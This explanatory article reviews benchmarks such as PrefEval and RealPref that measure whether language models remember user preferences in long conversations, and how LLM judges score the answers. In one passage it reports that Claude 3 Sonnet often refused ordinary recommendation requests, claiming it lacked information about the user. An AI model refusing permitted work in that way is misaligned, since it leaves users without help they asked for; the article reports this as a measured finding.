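| Claude 3 Haiku, 10 turns | 16% | 92% | 91% | 77% | 85% |
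| Claude 3 Haiku, 70 turns | 9% | 48% | 40% | 34% | 63% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, 300 turns | 7% | 32% | 19% | 30% | 51% |

At ten turns, the one-sentence reminder beat every other method for both models. RAG overtook it as the conversation grew, by the 70-turn mark for Haiku and the 300-turn mark for Sonnet. This is probably because RAG puts the user's earlier remark next to the question, while a reminder leaves the model to find it in 100,000 tokens.

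The rise from 8% to 70% shouldn't all be credited to retrieval, because the RAG prompt also reminds the model to adhere to any relevant preferences. The gap between RAG and the plain reminder, 15 points for Sonnet and 20 for Haiku at 300 turns, is a fairer estimate of what retrieval adds. To measure it properly, a tester would add the retrieved exchanges without the instruction, or put the same instruction next to five random exchanges.

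The chain-of-thought prompt also includes an instruction to follow preferences, but it was much less effective than the bare reminder, possibly because its examples feature other people's preferences. A vegan and someone with a phobia of insects appear just before the question, so the prompt needs an added explanation that these are not the preferences to follow.

The effectiveness of self-critique depended heavily on how the preference was stated. At ten turns, it brought Claude 3 Sonnet to 93% for preferences stated in one sentence, but only 43% for choice-based preferences and 47% for persona-driven ones. With a reminder, the same model stayed above 90% on all three. Self-critique can only correct conflicts the model detects, and Claude 3 Sonnet seems to have missed most of the less direct ones.

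Llama 3 70B is an exception to this pattern. At ten turns, it scored 46% with a reminder, 85% with RAG and 87% with self-critique, so a tester who tried only the reminder would have badly underestimated what it could do.

### Separating length from distance

Because PrefEval puts the preference first and the question last, a longer conversation always puts more distance between them. A falling score could therefore mean that the model struggles with long inputs or that it loses track of old remarks. RealPref lets a tester vary the length of the conversation and the distance between preference and question separately.

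Each invented user has a history of about 2,000 tokens, made up of sessions that reveal ten preferences and sessions about events in the user's life, such as graduating or starting a business. Each user also has three preferences that never appear in a conversation, which the model has to infer from the others. Guo and colleagues then add filler among these sessions or after the last of them.

| Setting | Filler among the sessions | Filler after the last session | Total tokens |
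|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | none | none | 2,000 |
| Normal | 35,000 | none | 37,000 |
| Long | 70,000 | none | 72,000 |
| Very Long | 140,000 | none | 142,000 |
| Extended | 35,000 | 105,000 | 142,000 |
| Extreme | 35,000 | 210,000 | 247,000 |

The useful comparison is between Very Long and Extended, which have the same total length. A preference from the middle of the user's history has about 70,000 tokens after it in Very Long and over 120,000 in Extended.

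RealPref's judge rated each free-text answer on how well it fitted the preference, whether it showed awareness of the preference, and whether it was useful. Guo and colleagues counted a decline only if it was statistically significant on all three ratings. With no reminder, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini declined at every step from Simple to Very Long, and again from Very Long to Extended, so for these two models distance mattered even when length stayed the same. DeepSeek-V4-Pro declined at every step up to Very Long but not from Very Long to Extended. Qwen3-235B declined only from Simple to Normal, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no consistent decline.

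The result for the GPT-5 models is stronger than it looks. In these tests, users revealed their preferences bit by bit over several sessions, so the model had to put the clues together. The Extended setting has less filler between the clues, which should have made that easier, but the scores still fell. These tests don't measure how well the models would follow a plainly stated preference, such as "I don't like jazz", at the same distances.

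Scores that stay flat as distance from the preference grows may be a bad sign. Guo and colleagues suggest that the models with little decline were hardly using the preferences to begin with, so more distance could not make them much worse. PrefEval's scores after ten turns are flat for much the same reason.

### From a plain statement to a trail of hints

RealPref also has a wider range of wordings than PrefEval. In the first two types, the user states a preference directly or mentions it explicitly during a chat about something else. In the third, the user avoids words like "prefer" and "dislike" and leaves the model to interpret the tone, for instance by wondering how people drag themselves onto a treadmill every day. The fourth spreads the evidence over several sessions. For example, a user says they are willing to try the gym, later admits they can't stick with it, and in a third session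 says a group dance class feels great.

Guo and colleagues compared the four types in the Normal setting, with free-text questions and no reminder. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did best when the user stated the preference directly, worse when the user mentioned it explicitly while discussing something else, and worst with hints. The two kinds of hint did not differ consistently. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, only the direct statement stood out from the rest. For Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B, the type made no consistent difference.

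The results for prompting largely agree with PrefEval's. In the Extended setting, a reminder, worked examples and RAG all helped the GPT-5 models by similar amounts, while RAG was best for Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At 247,000 tokens, RAG was best for the GPT-5 models too. The reminder added by far the fewest tokens, about 35 to an input of 147,000. It also changed how some models wrote. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers grew from 638 to 931 tokens on average, while GPT-5 mini's stayed about the same length.

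Reminders also helped with preferences that users had never expressed. For example, someone who chooses cruelty-free cosmetics for ethical reasons may well want eco-friendly cleaning products. Without a reminder, models did worse on these inferred preferences than on expressed ones. But Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B did better on inferred preferences with a reminder than on expressed preferences without one. For these three models, the lack of a reminder reduced performance more than the need to infer the preference did.

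A small additional experiment compared RAG with Mem0, a memory system that condenses a conversation into notes as the conversation proceeds. Qwen3-235B wrote the answers in the Extended setting. The figures are average ratings out of 5 for awareness of the preference.

| How the user expressed the preference | RAG | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 4.45 | 4.48 |
| Tone and style | 3.89 | 4.22 |
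| Experience over several sessions | 3.70 | 4.29 |

Notes and search perform equally well when the user states a preference directly. Notes seem to help when no single exchange contains the whole preference, because a search that returns separate exchanges may miss part of the evidence.

### Models from 2026

PrefEval's free-text scores are for models from 2024. The leaderboard in Amazon Science's *PrefEval Benchmark*, the project's code repository, lists ten models, none newer. In RealPref, distance still lowered the scores of GPT-5, from 2025, and longer histories lowered those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 2026. But RealPref's shortest setting with filler is 37,000 tokens long, so it can't show whether either model would still fail after ten turns.

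Some later studies reuse PrefEval with older models. *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, with 50 turns of filler after the preference. Given the raw conversation, the model scored 32% on explicit preferences in a multiple-choice version where guessing would give 25%. It scored 58% with notes from Mem0 and 89% with the paper's own trained memory system. Better memory helped this model a lot, but these results are weak evidence of how the strongest current models perform unaided.

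*PairPref* (2026) tests eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, in a set-up that resembles an assistant with stored memory. The input starts with a list of 16 memories, one of which is the preference, followed by a situation, some further dialogue and finally the request. By default, the input also includes an instruction to use memories when they are relevant. Finding a preference in such a list is probably no longer the hard part, since all ten models in *BenchPreS* (2026) could report every target preference in their memory when asked. But a list labelled as memories, with an instruction to use them, is closer to PrefEval's reminder condition than to its unprompted one. Even a perfect score on PairPref would not show whether a model would act on a passing remark about jazz from ten turns earlier.

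For models released in the second half of 2026, the evidence therefore doesn't show how far the early failures persist. Checking would take little compute. The 56 restaurant questions with ten turns of filler come to about 170,000 input tokens per condition, and a tester would need three conditions: no reminder, a reminder, and the no-preference control. The control would show how much of any improvement comes from changes in default answers since 2024. The tester should also check whether the developer trained the model on PrefEval's public questions, since Mistral 7B improved so much after training on them.

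## Scoring free text without a reference answer

After a model answers the question about New Orleans, someone has to decide whether the answer respects the user's dislike of jazz. The traditional automatic method measures how closely the model's answer resembles a reference answer written in advance. ROUGE, the word-matching score that LaMP uses for headlines, works this way.

Suppose the reference is "Take a swamp tour, then have gumbo in the Marigny". One model answers "Take a swamp tour, then hear jazz in the Marigny", which breaks the user's preference but scores 0.80 because eight of the ten words match. Another model respects the preference and suggests "Visit the old houses of the Garden District and eat Creole food". This answer scores only 0.09 because the only word it shares with the reference is "the".

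With enough reference answers, one would eventually resemble the Garden District suggestion, but the jazz answer would still score 0.80 against the first reference. *PREF* (Fu, Rahmani et al., 2025) adds that even measures that compare meanings instead of words ignore who the answer is for. Such a measure could score an evening of jazz in the Marigny highly because it is excellent advice for most visitors, even if it conflicts with the user's stated preferences.

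Searching an answer for words that name what the user dislikes doesn't work. If the user dislikes jazz, the search would wrongly flag advice to skip the jazz clubs. It would also miss "Catch a set at Preservation Hall", which breaks the preference because Preservation Hall is a jazz venue.

When there is no reference answer, testers give an LLM judge the user's stated preference and the model's answer, and ask whether the answer respects the preference. The judge's prompt takes the place of an answer key, so small differences in its wording can change the score.

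### PrefEval's four checks

PrefEval's judge is Claude 3 Sonnet. Zhao and colleagues run it four times on each answer, with a different yes-or-no question each time.

| Check | What the judge reads | What "yes" means |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | Preference, question, answer | The answer recommends something that contradicts the preference |
| Acknowledgement | Question, answer | The answer mentions a preference of the user's, whether or not it is the right one |
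| Hallucination | Preference, and the sentence that mentions it | The answer gets the preference wrong |
| Helpfulness | Question, answer | The answer gives specific, relevant advice and doesn't apologise for missing information |

In an invented example, a user has said "I don't like jazz" and the model answers, "Since you're not a jazz fan, spend the morning in the Garden District and the afternoon on a swamp tour. In the evening, catch a set at Preservation Hall." The violation check should return "yes", provided the judge model identifies Preservation Hall as a jazz venue. The acknowledgement check also returns "yes" and quotes the opening words. The hallucination check compares those words with the user's statement and returns "no", since they mean the same. The answer is specific and relevant, so it passes the helpfulness check.

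Zhao and colleagues then turn the four results into error types.

| Error type | Helpful? | Violates? | Acknowledges? | Hallucinates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful response | No | No | Either | – |
| Preference-unaware violation | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| Inconsistency violation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Preference hallucination violation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The sample answer is an inconsistency violation. It would be a preference-unaware violation if it didn't mention the user's taste in music, and a preference hallucination violation if it opened with "Since you love jazz". If it suggested a cooking class instead of Preservation Hall, it would match no row, and PrefEval would count it as correct.

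In the published table, whether an answer passes depends only on the violation and helpfulness checks, and the other two are used to sort failures into types. PrefEval therefore counts an invented preference as an error only when the answer also breaks the real one. An answer that begins "Since you love opera" and then suggests a swamp tour and a cooking class will pass, even though the user never mentioned opera.

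### Answers that fall between the rows

Some answers violate a preference and are also unhelpful. For example, a model might write "I'm sorry, I have no record of your preferences, but most visitors enjoy the jazz clubs on Frenchmen Street." The recommendation breaks the preference, and the apology makes the answer unhelpful by PrefEval's definition. No row in the table covers such an answer, because all three kinds of violation require a helpful answer and the unhelpful category excludes violations.

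Zhao and colleagues define preference-following accuracy as the absence of any error type. Read literally, this definition counts the answer that apologizes and then suggests jazz clubs as a success, which is almost certainly not intended. Anyone reusing the benchmark should check how the scoring script treats such answers before relying on its totals. A simpler rule avoids the problem by passing an answer only if the violation check returns "no" and the helpfulness check returns "yes".

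The gap probably matters little in the zero-shot condition, where models mostly gave ordinary recommendations without mentioning any preference. It could matter more with a reminder or another prompting method. Under those conditions, Claude 3 Sonnet often refused to answer on the grounds that it lacked information about the user, and unhelpful answers became more common as conversations grew longer.

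The violation prompt also leaves some answers uncovered. The judge should say "yes" if an answer makes a recommendation that contradicts the preference, gives no reason for it, and doesn't acknowledge the preference. It should say "no" if the answer acknowledges the preference and explains either the conflicting option or how to avoid the conflict. The Preservation Hall answer fits neither description because it acknowledges the preference but explains nothing.

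Claude 3 Sonnet must have given a "yes" for some answers of this kind, because Zhao and colleagues report inconsistency violations and the table requires a "yes" for them. A different judge might take the wording more literally and answer "no". A tester who replaces Claude 3 Sonnet with a newer judge should first run both on the same few hundred answers. Otherwise, a change in the score could come from the judge rather than the models under test.

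PrefEval's helpfulness check fails any answer that starts by saying the model can't take the user's preferences into account, even if good recommendations follow. A test of preference following has some reason to do this, because there is no evidence that the model used the preference. Still, a user who wanted to avoid jazz might not mind the apology if the itinerary had none.

### Three scales from 1 to 5

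Guo and colleagues criticise PrefEval's yes-or-no scoring as too coarse. RealPref's judge, Claude Sonnet 4, instead rates each answer from 1 to 5 on three scales. The alignment scale measures how well the content fits the preference, using a scoring guide that depends on the type of preference. The other two measure awareness of the preference and the quality of the answer.

| Score | Awareness | Answer quality |
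|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doesn't mention the preference | Off topic |
| 2 | Mentions it incompletely or incorrectly | On topic, but no useful advice |
| 3 | States it correctly, but the advice would suit anyone | Vague advice, or good advice with an apology |
| 4 | States it correctly and builds it into the advice | Specific and useful |
| 5 | Stays centred on it throughout | Detailed, with several helpful ideas |

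The finer scales separate some answers that PrefEval scores the same. An itinerary with a single jazz club scores higher for alignment than one made up entirely of jazz clubs, while PrefEval counts both as violations. Good suggestions that come with an apology score 3 for quality instead of failing.

The awareness scale assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that a model aware of a preference will mention it when using it. But a friend who knows you dislike jazz may suggest a swamp tour and a good restaurant without explaining why the list has no music. Under RealPref's guide, the same answer from a model would score 1 for awareness, 4 for alignment and probably 4 for quality.

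Requiring an answer to mention the user's preference is reasonable because, if an answer contains no jazz and doesn't mention the user's taste, the judge can't tell whether the model used the preference or avoided jazz by luck. The requirement removes most of the lucky cases without a no-preference control. However, it also scores tactful answers as if the model hadn't used the preference, and a model can raise its score by mentioning the preference more often.

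Averaging the three scales would make this worse. The Preservation Hall answer would score 3 or 4 for awareness, 2 for alignment and perhaps 4 for quality, an average of 3.0 to 3.3. The tactful answer without any jazz averages 3.0. Ranking by the average alone would therefore place the Preservation Hall answer, which breaks the preference, level with the tactful answer or above it. Guo and colleagues report the scales separately, and anyone using their guide should do the same.

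The assumption also affects comparisons between prompting methods. RealPref's reminder tells the model to recall the preference before answering, and its worked examples all include a reply that mentions the preference, with phrases like "Given your preference for boutique guesthouses". Both are likely to raise the awareness score by encouraging the model to mention the preference. A rise in alignment is better evidence that the advice itself improved, although the top alignment score also requires explanations centred on the preference.

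A model could avoid violating any preferences by saying very little, so answer quality is worth measuring too. But the top quality score requires several helpful ideas, which favours longer lists, and these violate preferences more often. Some models may therefore improve on one scale while getting worse on the other.

### A scoring guide for each question

PrefEval and RealPref apply fixed instructions to every question. Fu and colleagues' method, PREF, has a model write a new scoring guide for each question. In their experiments, the same model carries out all three of PREF's steps.

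The model first lists what any good answer to the question should do, without considering the user. For the New Orleans trip, the list might include accurate information, a sensible route and a range of prices. The model then reorders the list for this particular user, adds anything missing, such as "avoids jazz venues", and scores the answer against the revised list. This separates the requirements every user shares from those specific to one person, and anyone can read the list to see why an answer scored badly.

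With GPT-4.1 Mini, the general list contained about ten requirements per question, and the model added fewer than one on average. Fu and colleagues found words such as "dislike" and "avoid" in about a quarter of the additions but in none of the general requirements. A judge given only the general requirements would therefore not have been told to check for things the user wanted to avoid.

Fu and colleagues tested PREF on 200 multiple-choice questions from PrefEval, each with four candidate answers, only one of which respects the preference. PREF gave that answer the highest score on 92% of questions with Llama 3 8B and Claude 3 Haiku, 97% with Llama 3 70B and 98% with GPT-4.1 Mini. These are good results, but finding the one acceptable option among four is easier than noticing a single violation in a long response, such as one jazz venue in an itinerary.

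Fu and colleagues compare these figures with PrefEval's own results on multiple-choice questions, where the same models scored 84% to 91% with a reminder and 27% to 37% without one. That comparison favors PREF, because it gives the model the preference directly, whereas in PrefEval the models had to work it out from a conversation. A fairer comparison would be with a judge that receives the preference but no guide.

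The closest test in the paper leaves out the step that adapts the guide to the user. Without it, accuracy fell for the other models but rose 0.1 points for Llama 3 70B, so that model's accuracy didn't depend on the adapted guide. Either it could still read the preference while scoring, or it could identify the right answer from the options alone.

Fu and colleagues also calculated the average error, treating 10 as the ideal score for the right answer and 0 for each wrong one. It was about 1.4 points for Llama 3 70B and 2.6 for Llama 3 8B. The smaller model usually ranked the right answer first but sometimes scored wrong ones too high, so it would be more useful for choosing the better of two answers than for deciding whether a single answer is acceptable.

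A single total score can also hide a serious violation. If "avoids jazz venues" is one requirement among eleven, an otherwise excellent answer that recommends a jazz club may still score well. That might be tolerable for a mild dislike, but not for a peanut allergy, where the tester should fail any answer that violates the requirement, whatever its total score.

Fu and colleagues conclude that PREF agrees closely with human judgement, but they report no new human ratings. Part of their evidence comes from the short notes that accompany PrefEval's questions. They compared a model's ranking of the requirements after reading the preference with its ranking after reading the note, and found correlations of 0.62 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 0.47 for Llama 3 70B. They describe the notes as human explanations of why an answer is right, but PrefEval's notes were drafted by Claude 3 Sonnet and explain why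 the question is hard. The correlations are therefore weak evidence of what people think of the answers.

### Checking the judge

The usual way to validate a judge is to have people grade some of the same answers. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 randomly chosen evaluations by hand and found errors in ten (5%). With a sample of that size, the true error rate could plausibly be from 3% to 9%.

An "evaluation" could mean one yes-or-no check or the verdict on a whole answer. Two checks decide whether an answer passes, so if each check is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of those two will be wrong for nearly 10% of answers. Zhao and colleagues also combine both kinds of error into a single rate, so readers can't tell whether the judge tended to pass bad answers or fail good ones.

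Claude 3 Sonnet graded the answers and was also one of the models tested, so it may have favoured its own. The restaurant questions show no obvious sign of this, since it scored itself slightly lower than GPT-4o and o1-preview when the conversation included a reminder and ten turns of filler.

Guo and colleagues tested their judge more thoroughly. Two people practised with the scoring guide and then independently scored the same 20 answers. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On 100 answers, Claude Sonnet 4's scores correlated with human scores at 0.88 overall and 0.89 for alignment. The human scorers were graduate students who had contributed to the benchmark, so they probably understood the guide better than outsiders would.

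As a further check, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 2,000 answers that it had not written. Its scores agreed less with Claude Sonnet 4's on whether an answer fitted the preference (a correlation of 0.82) than on the answer's general quality (0.89).

Correlation shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. A judge that scored every answer one point too high would correlate perfectly with the human scores, but it would give a 3, which counts as acceptable, to violations that people scored 2. Correlation also tends to be high when a sample has many very good and very bad answers, because these are fairly easy to tell apart. In RealPref, scores of 1, 2 and 5 were more common than 3 and 4. A tester who wants a pass rate should report how often the judge and the human scorers disagree about which answers pass.

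Some judging tasks are easier because the designers have written down the correct choice. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests models that carry out tasks on a simulated phone. A user might ask the model to book "my usual restaurant for tomorrow", without naming the restaurant, the time or the number of guests. The benchmark specifies the intended value of each. An LLM judge reads the record of the model's actions, including screenshots, and marks each requirement as met or not met. The judge only has to check whether the model booked the right restaurant, not decide whether the user would enjoy it.

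Splitting a task into requirements also shows which kinds of requirement a model misses. Claude Opus 5 met 91.6% of the requirements about carrying out the requested operations, but only 69.4% of those about matching the choices to the user. It met every requirement in 47.7% of the tasks. This last figure is especially sensitive to the judge's mistakes, since one wrong verdict can fail a whole task. Tasks have about five requirements on average. If a judge wrongly failed 5% of met requirements, a perfect model would pass only about 77% of five-requirement tasks.

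None of these checks guarantees that a judge will work on a new set of constraints. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tests how well judges rank several answers by how closely they follow an instruction. It covers many kinds of instructions and constraints, and reports "significant deficiencies" in current judge models. Judging whether an answer follows an instruction differs from judging whether it respects a remembered preference, but both require detecting when one detail of a fluent answer breaks a rule.

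### How judging errors change a score

The effect of a judge's errors depends on how many answers are actually good. Let a be the true accuracy, meaning the share of answers that deserve to pass. Let r be the share of good answers that the judge rejects, and s the share of bad answers that slip through. The measured accuracy is then

m = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)s.

Suppose r and s are both 5%. If the true accuracy is 7%, the judge correctly passes 6.65% of all answers and mistakenly passes another 4.65%, so the measured accuracy is 11.3%. About two in five of the passes are mistakes. If the true accuracy is 50%, the two kinds of error cancel out and the measured accuracy is 50%. If the true accuracy is 99%, the measured accuracy is about 94%.

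Solving the equation for a gives the correction:

a = (m − s)/(1 − r − s).

For a measured accuracy of 11.3%, the formula recovers the true accuracy of (0.113 − 0.05)/0.9 = 7%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how many people have a disease from a test that is sometimes wrong. It also shows that scoring errors shrink the measured differences between models. With these error rates, a true gap of ten points appears as nine.

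The correction depends on accurate estimates of r and s. If r is 5% and s could be anywhere from 3% to 9%, a measured accuracy of 11.3% could mean a true accuracy anywhere from about 9% down to 3%. The limited number of questions adds further uncertainty.

PrefEval's 5% judge error rate doesn't fit all of its scores. Claude 3 Sonnet averaged 99% with a reminder after ten turns. If the judge had rejected 5% of good answers, no score could have exceeded 95%, so it must have rejected about 1% or fewer of the good answers in this setting. Claude 3 Haiku scored 1.8% on the restaurant questions after 300 turns without a reminder. For that score, an s of 5% makes the formula give an impossible negative accuracy.

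The restaurant score alone could be due to chance, but other topics show the same pattern. On Claude 3 Haiku's seven lowest-scoring topics in that condition, the judge passed only 3 of 383 answers. If it passed 5% of bad answers, it should have passed about 19. Picking the lowest topics exaggerates the contrast, but probably not enough to explain all of it.

The judge therefore seems to have been more than 95% accurate on the clearest successes and failures. Its errors may have mostly involved more ambiguous answers, or the acknowledgement and hallucination checks, which don't affect whether an answer passes. Either explanation would make PrefEval's very low scores more credible, because the judge would have passed few bad answers.

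A judge's error rate can also differ between the models it scores. If a judge tends to miss violations in long answers, models that write at length will score too high, and applying the same correction to every model won't remove that advantage. The human check should cover each model and condition that the tester plans to compare.

A random sample is not the best way to do this when scores are low. With a true accuracy of 7%, a sample of 200 answers contains only about 14 good ones, too few to estimate r. The tester can instead draw separate samples from the answers the judge passed and those it failed. If people confirm a share k of the passes and overturn a share t of the failures, then

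a = mk + (1 − m)t.

In the example, people would confirm about 59% of the passes and overturn about 0.4% of the failures, which again gives 7%. This version doesn't require separate estimates of r and s, but it still requires checking a good number of failures, because when most answers fail, a small change in t has a large effect on the result.

### Whose judgement is the standard?

These corrections treat the human verdict as the truth. But the people who checked PrefEval's judge and the graduate students who scored RealPref were not the users who had stated the preferences. They could tell whether an answer followed a stated preference, but not whether it would satisfy the person who stated it.

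The two scorers had practised with the same guide, so their kappa of 0.77 mainly shows that people can apply the guide consistently. It doesn't show that their scores match the user's own judgment. Both could agree that a brass band at a street parade counts as jazz, even though the user would have loved it.

The users in synthetic benchmarks such as PrefEval and RealPref exist only as text, so a scorer can't ask them about their preferences. If the text doesn't mention brass bands, there is no fact about whether the user minds them. A tester can add a sentence about brass bands to the user's profile, but then the writer of the profile is making the decision instead of the scorer.

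iPrefBench does include a user that the model can question. A language model plays this user, answering from a hidden profile that covers 13 areas of the person's life and, for some tasks, from further hidden details. This works well for facts such as how many people are coming to dinner. If the profile doesn't cover a question, though, the simulated user can only make something up. Asking it whether an answer was satisfactory would produce another model's opinion based on the same profile.

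Ning and colleagues also made the correct choices clearer than they would be in real life. When a user's history contained weak or mixed evidence of a preference, human reviewers changed the history until it clearly supported one. This makes sense if the judge needs a definite answer to check, but real histories often contain mixed evidence, and a benchmark built this way is a weaker test of how a model would handle them.

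Real conversations solve part of the problem, because the people in them state their own preferences in their own words. A tester could take a stated preference from WildChat, the collection of real chats that Guo and colleagues used for comparison, write a question to follow it and have a model answer. But the person who stated the preference will never see the answer, so an outsider still has to judge it.

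LaMP uses records of what people chose as reference answers in some of its tasks, but no such record exists for a new itinerary. Records of past behaviour can also mislead, since someone who once went to a jazz club may have gone to please a friend.

Giving a judge more information about the user seems to help. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work on a judge called PerSE, whose scores correlated better with human ratings once it received a description of the user's preferences. That is a reason to show the judge the preference, as PrefEval and RealPref do. Measuring how close such a judge comes to the user's own verdict still requires ratings from that user.

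A direct test would start with people who have real chat histories, such as those who donated theirs to Dash and colleagues. Each participant would read answers to questions they might ask, without knowing which model wrote them, and judge separately whether each answer breaks their stated preference and whether they are happy with it. Strangers and an LLM judge would rate the same answers after reading only the stated preference. Comparing their ratings with the participants' would show how well outsiders judge compliance. The participants' two judgments would also show how much of a user's satisfaction compliance explains.

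Even modest disagreement could distort low scores. Suppose, as an invented example, that the judge disagrees with human scorers on 5% of answers and the scorers disagree with the user on 10%, independently and in both directions. The judge then disagrees with the user on 14% of answers. If 7% of the answers respect the user's preference, the judge will report 19%. A validation study that compared the judge only with the scorers would measure the 5% disagreement between them, but not the scorers' disagreement with the user.

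### When the statement settles the matter

The usual defence of outside judges is that a careful stranger can apply a clear constraint as well as the user can, because it needs no interpretation. If a user says "I don't eat fish" and the model recommends grilled salmon, the answer breaks the preference even if the recipe is good.

This is a good defence for much of PrefEval. Most of its published examples rule something out, and many violations are obvious. If a user refuses to drive anything but an electric car and the model recommends a petrol one, nobody needs to ask the user whether that was a mistake. Such cases probably account for much of the low zero-shot scores.

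The defence is weaker for foods at the edge of a category, because "I don't eat fish" doesn't include the person's reason or what they count as fish. Worcestershire sauce usually contains anchovies, and many Thai dishes contain fish sauce. Someone who dislikes the taste of fish might not mind either, but someone with a fish allergy would need to avoid both. Prawns are not fish, but some people who say they don't eat fish mean seafood in general.

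Some of PrefEval's items depend on this kind of interpretation. In one, a user who isn't a fan of streaming and prefers physical formats like vinyl asks for great new music albums. Suppose a model names five albums without mentioning formats. The user's wording is compatible with either a pass or a fail. One scorer might pass the answer because the user can look for the records on vinyl, while another might fail it because, according to PrefEval's note, the answer should recommend albums available in physical formats.

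Another user avoids historic hotels because they are "too old-fashioned", and asks for the best hotels in Rome. An answer that recommends a hotel with modern rooms inside a seventeenth-century palace breaks the preference as stated but may satisfy the reason behind it. Scorers will fail the answer if they follow the wording and pass it if they follow the reason. Two scorers who share either reading can get a high kappa.

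A tester can reduce disagreement between judges by stating the limits in the preference itself, as in "I don't eat fish or shellfish, and that includes sauces". But few users talk this way, and a test made up of such sentences would leave out the ordinary task of interpreting less explicit preferences. The tester could instead keep the natural wording and have judges flag answers whose score depends on what the user meant.

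If whether an answer respects the preference depends on what the user meant, it can be counted first as respecting the preference and then as breaking it, which gives a range for accuracy. For example, if 60 of 100 answers clearly respect the preference, 30 clearly break it and 10 could be either, the accuracy is between 60% and 70%. More scorers won't narrow that range, because none of them knows what the user meant.

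## Scoring retrieval when no document is labelled as right

An assistant that searches before it answers can go wrong during the search. If a user wants to avoid jazz clubs and the search returns five pages about them, the itinerary will probably include one. A judge who reads only the itinerary can't tell whether the search or the writing caused the mistake, so it makes sense to score the search separately.

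An assistant planning the New Orleans trip may run two searches. One covers the user's past conversations and should return "I don't like jazz". The other covers travel guides, web pages or an encyclopedia and should return pages about New Orleans that suit someone who dislikes jazz. The tester knows the right result of the first search because they put the remark into the conversation, but usually nobody has labelled the right pages for the second.

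### Searching for the user's own words

When the user states a preference once, a tester can score the search with a few lines of code and no judge. The tester records which turn contains the statement, runs the search for every question, and counts how often that turn is among the results the assistant will read.

Retrieval is harder to score when the evidence for an answer is scattered. In *Weaver*, Zheng, Mao and Shi (2026) used 120 questions from PersonaMem, a benchmark about users whose circumstances and tastes change over time. They grouped the questions by how many fragments of past conversation are needed to justify an answer, and counted a search as successful only if it returned a complete set. They compared direct search by embedding similarity with their own method, also called Weaver, which uses clues in the fragments it has found to word the next search. In a separate test,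 they skipped the search and gave a model all the fragments it needed, mixed with distracting ones.

| Fragments needed | Complete set found, direct search | Complete set found, Weaver | Right answers when given the fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 94.2% | 95.8% | 89.2% |
| Two | 81.7% | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| Three or more | 72.5% | 81.7% | 72.5% |

Each figure covers 40 questions run three times, so the largest gain from Weaver, 9.2 points, is 11 attempts out of 120. Search and answering need separate scores because a better search cannot fix every error. In the last column, the model had every necessary fragment in its input and still got 27.5% of the hardest questions wrong.

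### Three faults in existing datasets

When the assistant searches for outside information, no document is labelled as the right one to retrieve. Lee and colleagues looked for a dataset that could test this kind of search and found three faults in the existing ones.

Some datasets lack either the preference or the question. Nobody can say which page would help a user who dislikes jazz without knowing what the user asked. If the dataset has only a question about New Orleans, any good page about the city will do.

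Other datasets have both, but the preference rarely conflicts with the usual answer to the question. A search program that knows nothing about the user then does about as well as one that uses the preference.

The third fault is that no dataset has gold labels showing which documents both answer a question and fit the user's preference. PrefEval largely avoids the first two faults, but it wasn't designed to test searches of outside documents, so it lacks these labels too.

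### PrefWiki, PrefRQ and PrefELI5

Lee and colleagues responded by building three benchmarks modelled on PrefEval. For PrefWiki, they kept 583 of PrefEval's 1,000 explicit preferences that correspond to subjects in Wikipedia, and had a language model write requests for suggestions. For example, one user who dislikes pickup trucks because they are too large and impractical asks which vehicles are known for their towing capacity.

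The other two benchmarks start from existing questions, and a model invents a preference for each one. PrefRQ uses Researchy Questions, a collection of open-ended queries such as "is capital punishment justified". The user who asks that question prefers moral philosophy to legal or political considerations. PrefELI5 uses ELI5, a collection of questions from people who wanted something explained simply.

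A model then rejected pairs in which the question contradicted the preference or already agreed with it. It also rejected pairs in which the usual answer to the question would rarely break the preference, but Lee and colleagues skipped this check for PrefRQ because its questions are highly subjective. However, a subjective question can still have a usual answer that suits the user.

The prompt for this check also seems to contain a mistake. Its text correctly describes a weak pair as one whose natural answer rarely violates the preference, but the formula it gives is P(answer | question) ≪ P(answer | preference, question). If "answer" means one that respects the preference, this inequality describes a strong pair, because knowing the preference makes such an answer much more likely. A model that followed the formula instead of the text would have discarded the best items.

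Finally, Lee and colleagues randomly grouped the preferences into invented users with ten preferences each, using a model to check each group for contradictions. They also made a version of PrefEval in the same format.

| Benchmark | Users | Preferences | Questions | Texts searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefWiki | 57 | 570 | 2,850 | 10,000 Wikipedia articles |
| PrefRQ | 90 | 900 | 900 | The same articles |
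| PrefELI5 | 73 | 730 | 730 | 2,000 web documents |
| PrefEval version | 57 | 570 | 570 | 10,000 extracts from chats |

The experiments searched only these random samples, not the full sources of 6.9 million Wikipedia articles and 16.4 million web documents. The PrefWiki sample contains 0.14% of the Wikipedia articles. If 100 Wikipedia articles would suit a question, the chance that the sample contains at least one is about 13%. Many PrefWiki questions may therefore have no right document in the sample.

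The PrefEval version also differs from the original by searching extracts from strangers' chats. The search program receives the user's preferences directly. Despite its name, this version doesn't test whether a search can find the user's own remark.

### Grading the answer instead of the documents

Lee and colleagues built these benchmarks to test EPIC, their three-step method for searching on phones and other devices with little memory.

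1. It computes embeddings for every passage and for the user's ten preferences, and keeps a passage only if its similarity to at least one preference is 0.3 or more.
2. A language model reads each remaining passage and discards it if it isn't relevant to a preference. For the others, the model writes a short instruction on how to read the passage in light of the preference. EPIC stores the embedding of this instruction instead of the passage's own.
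3. When a question arrives, EPIC finds the preference most similar to it, adds the two embeddings together, and rescales the sum to length one. It searches the instructions with the result and retrieves the passages attached to the best five.

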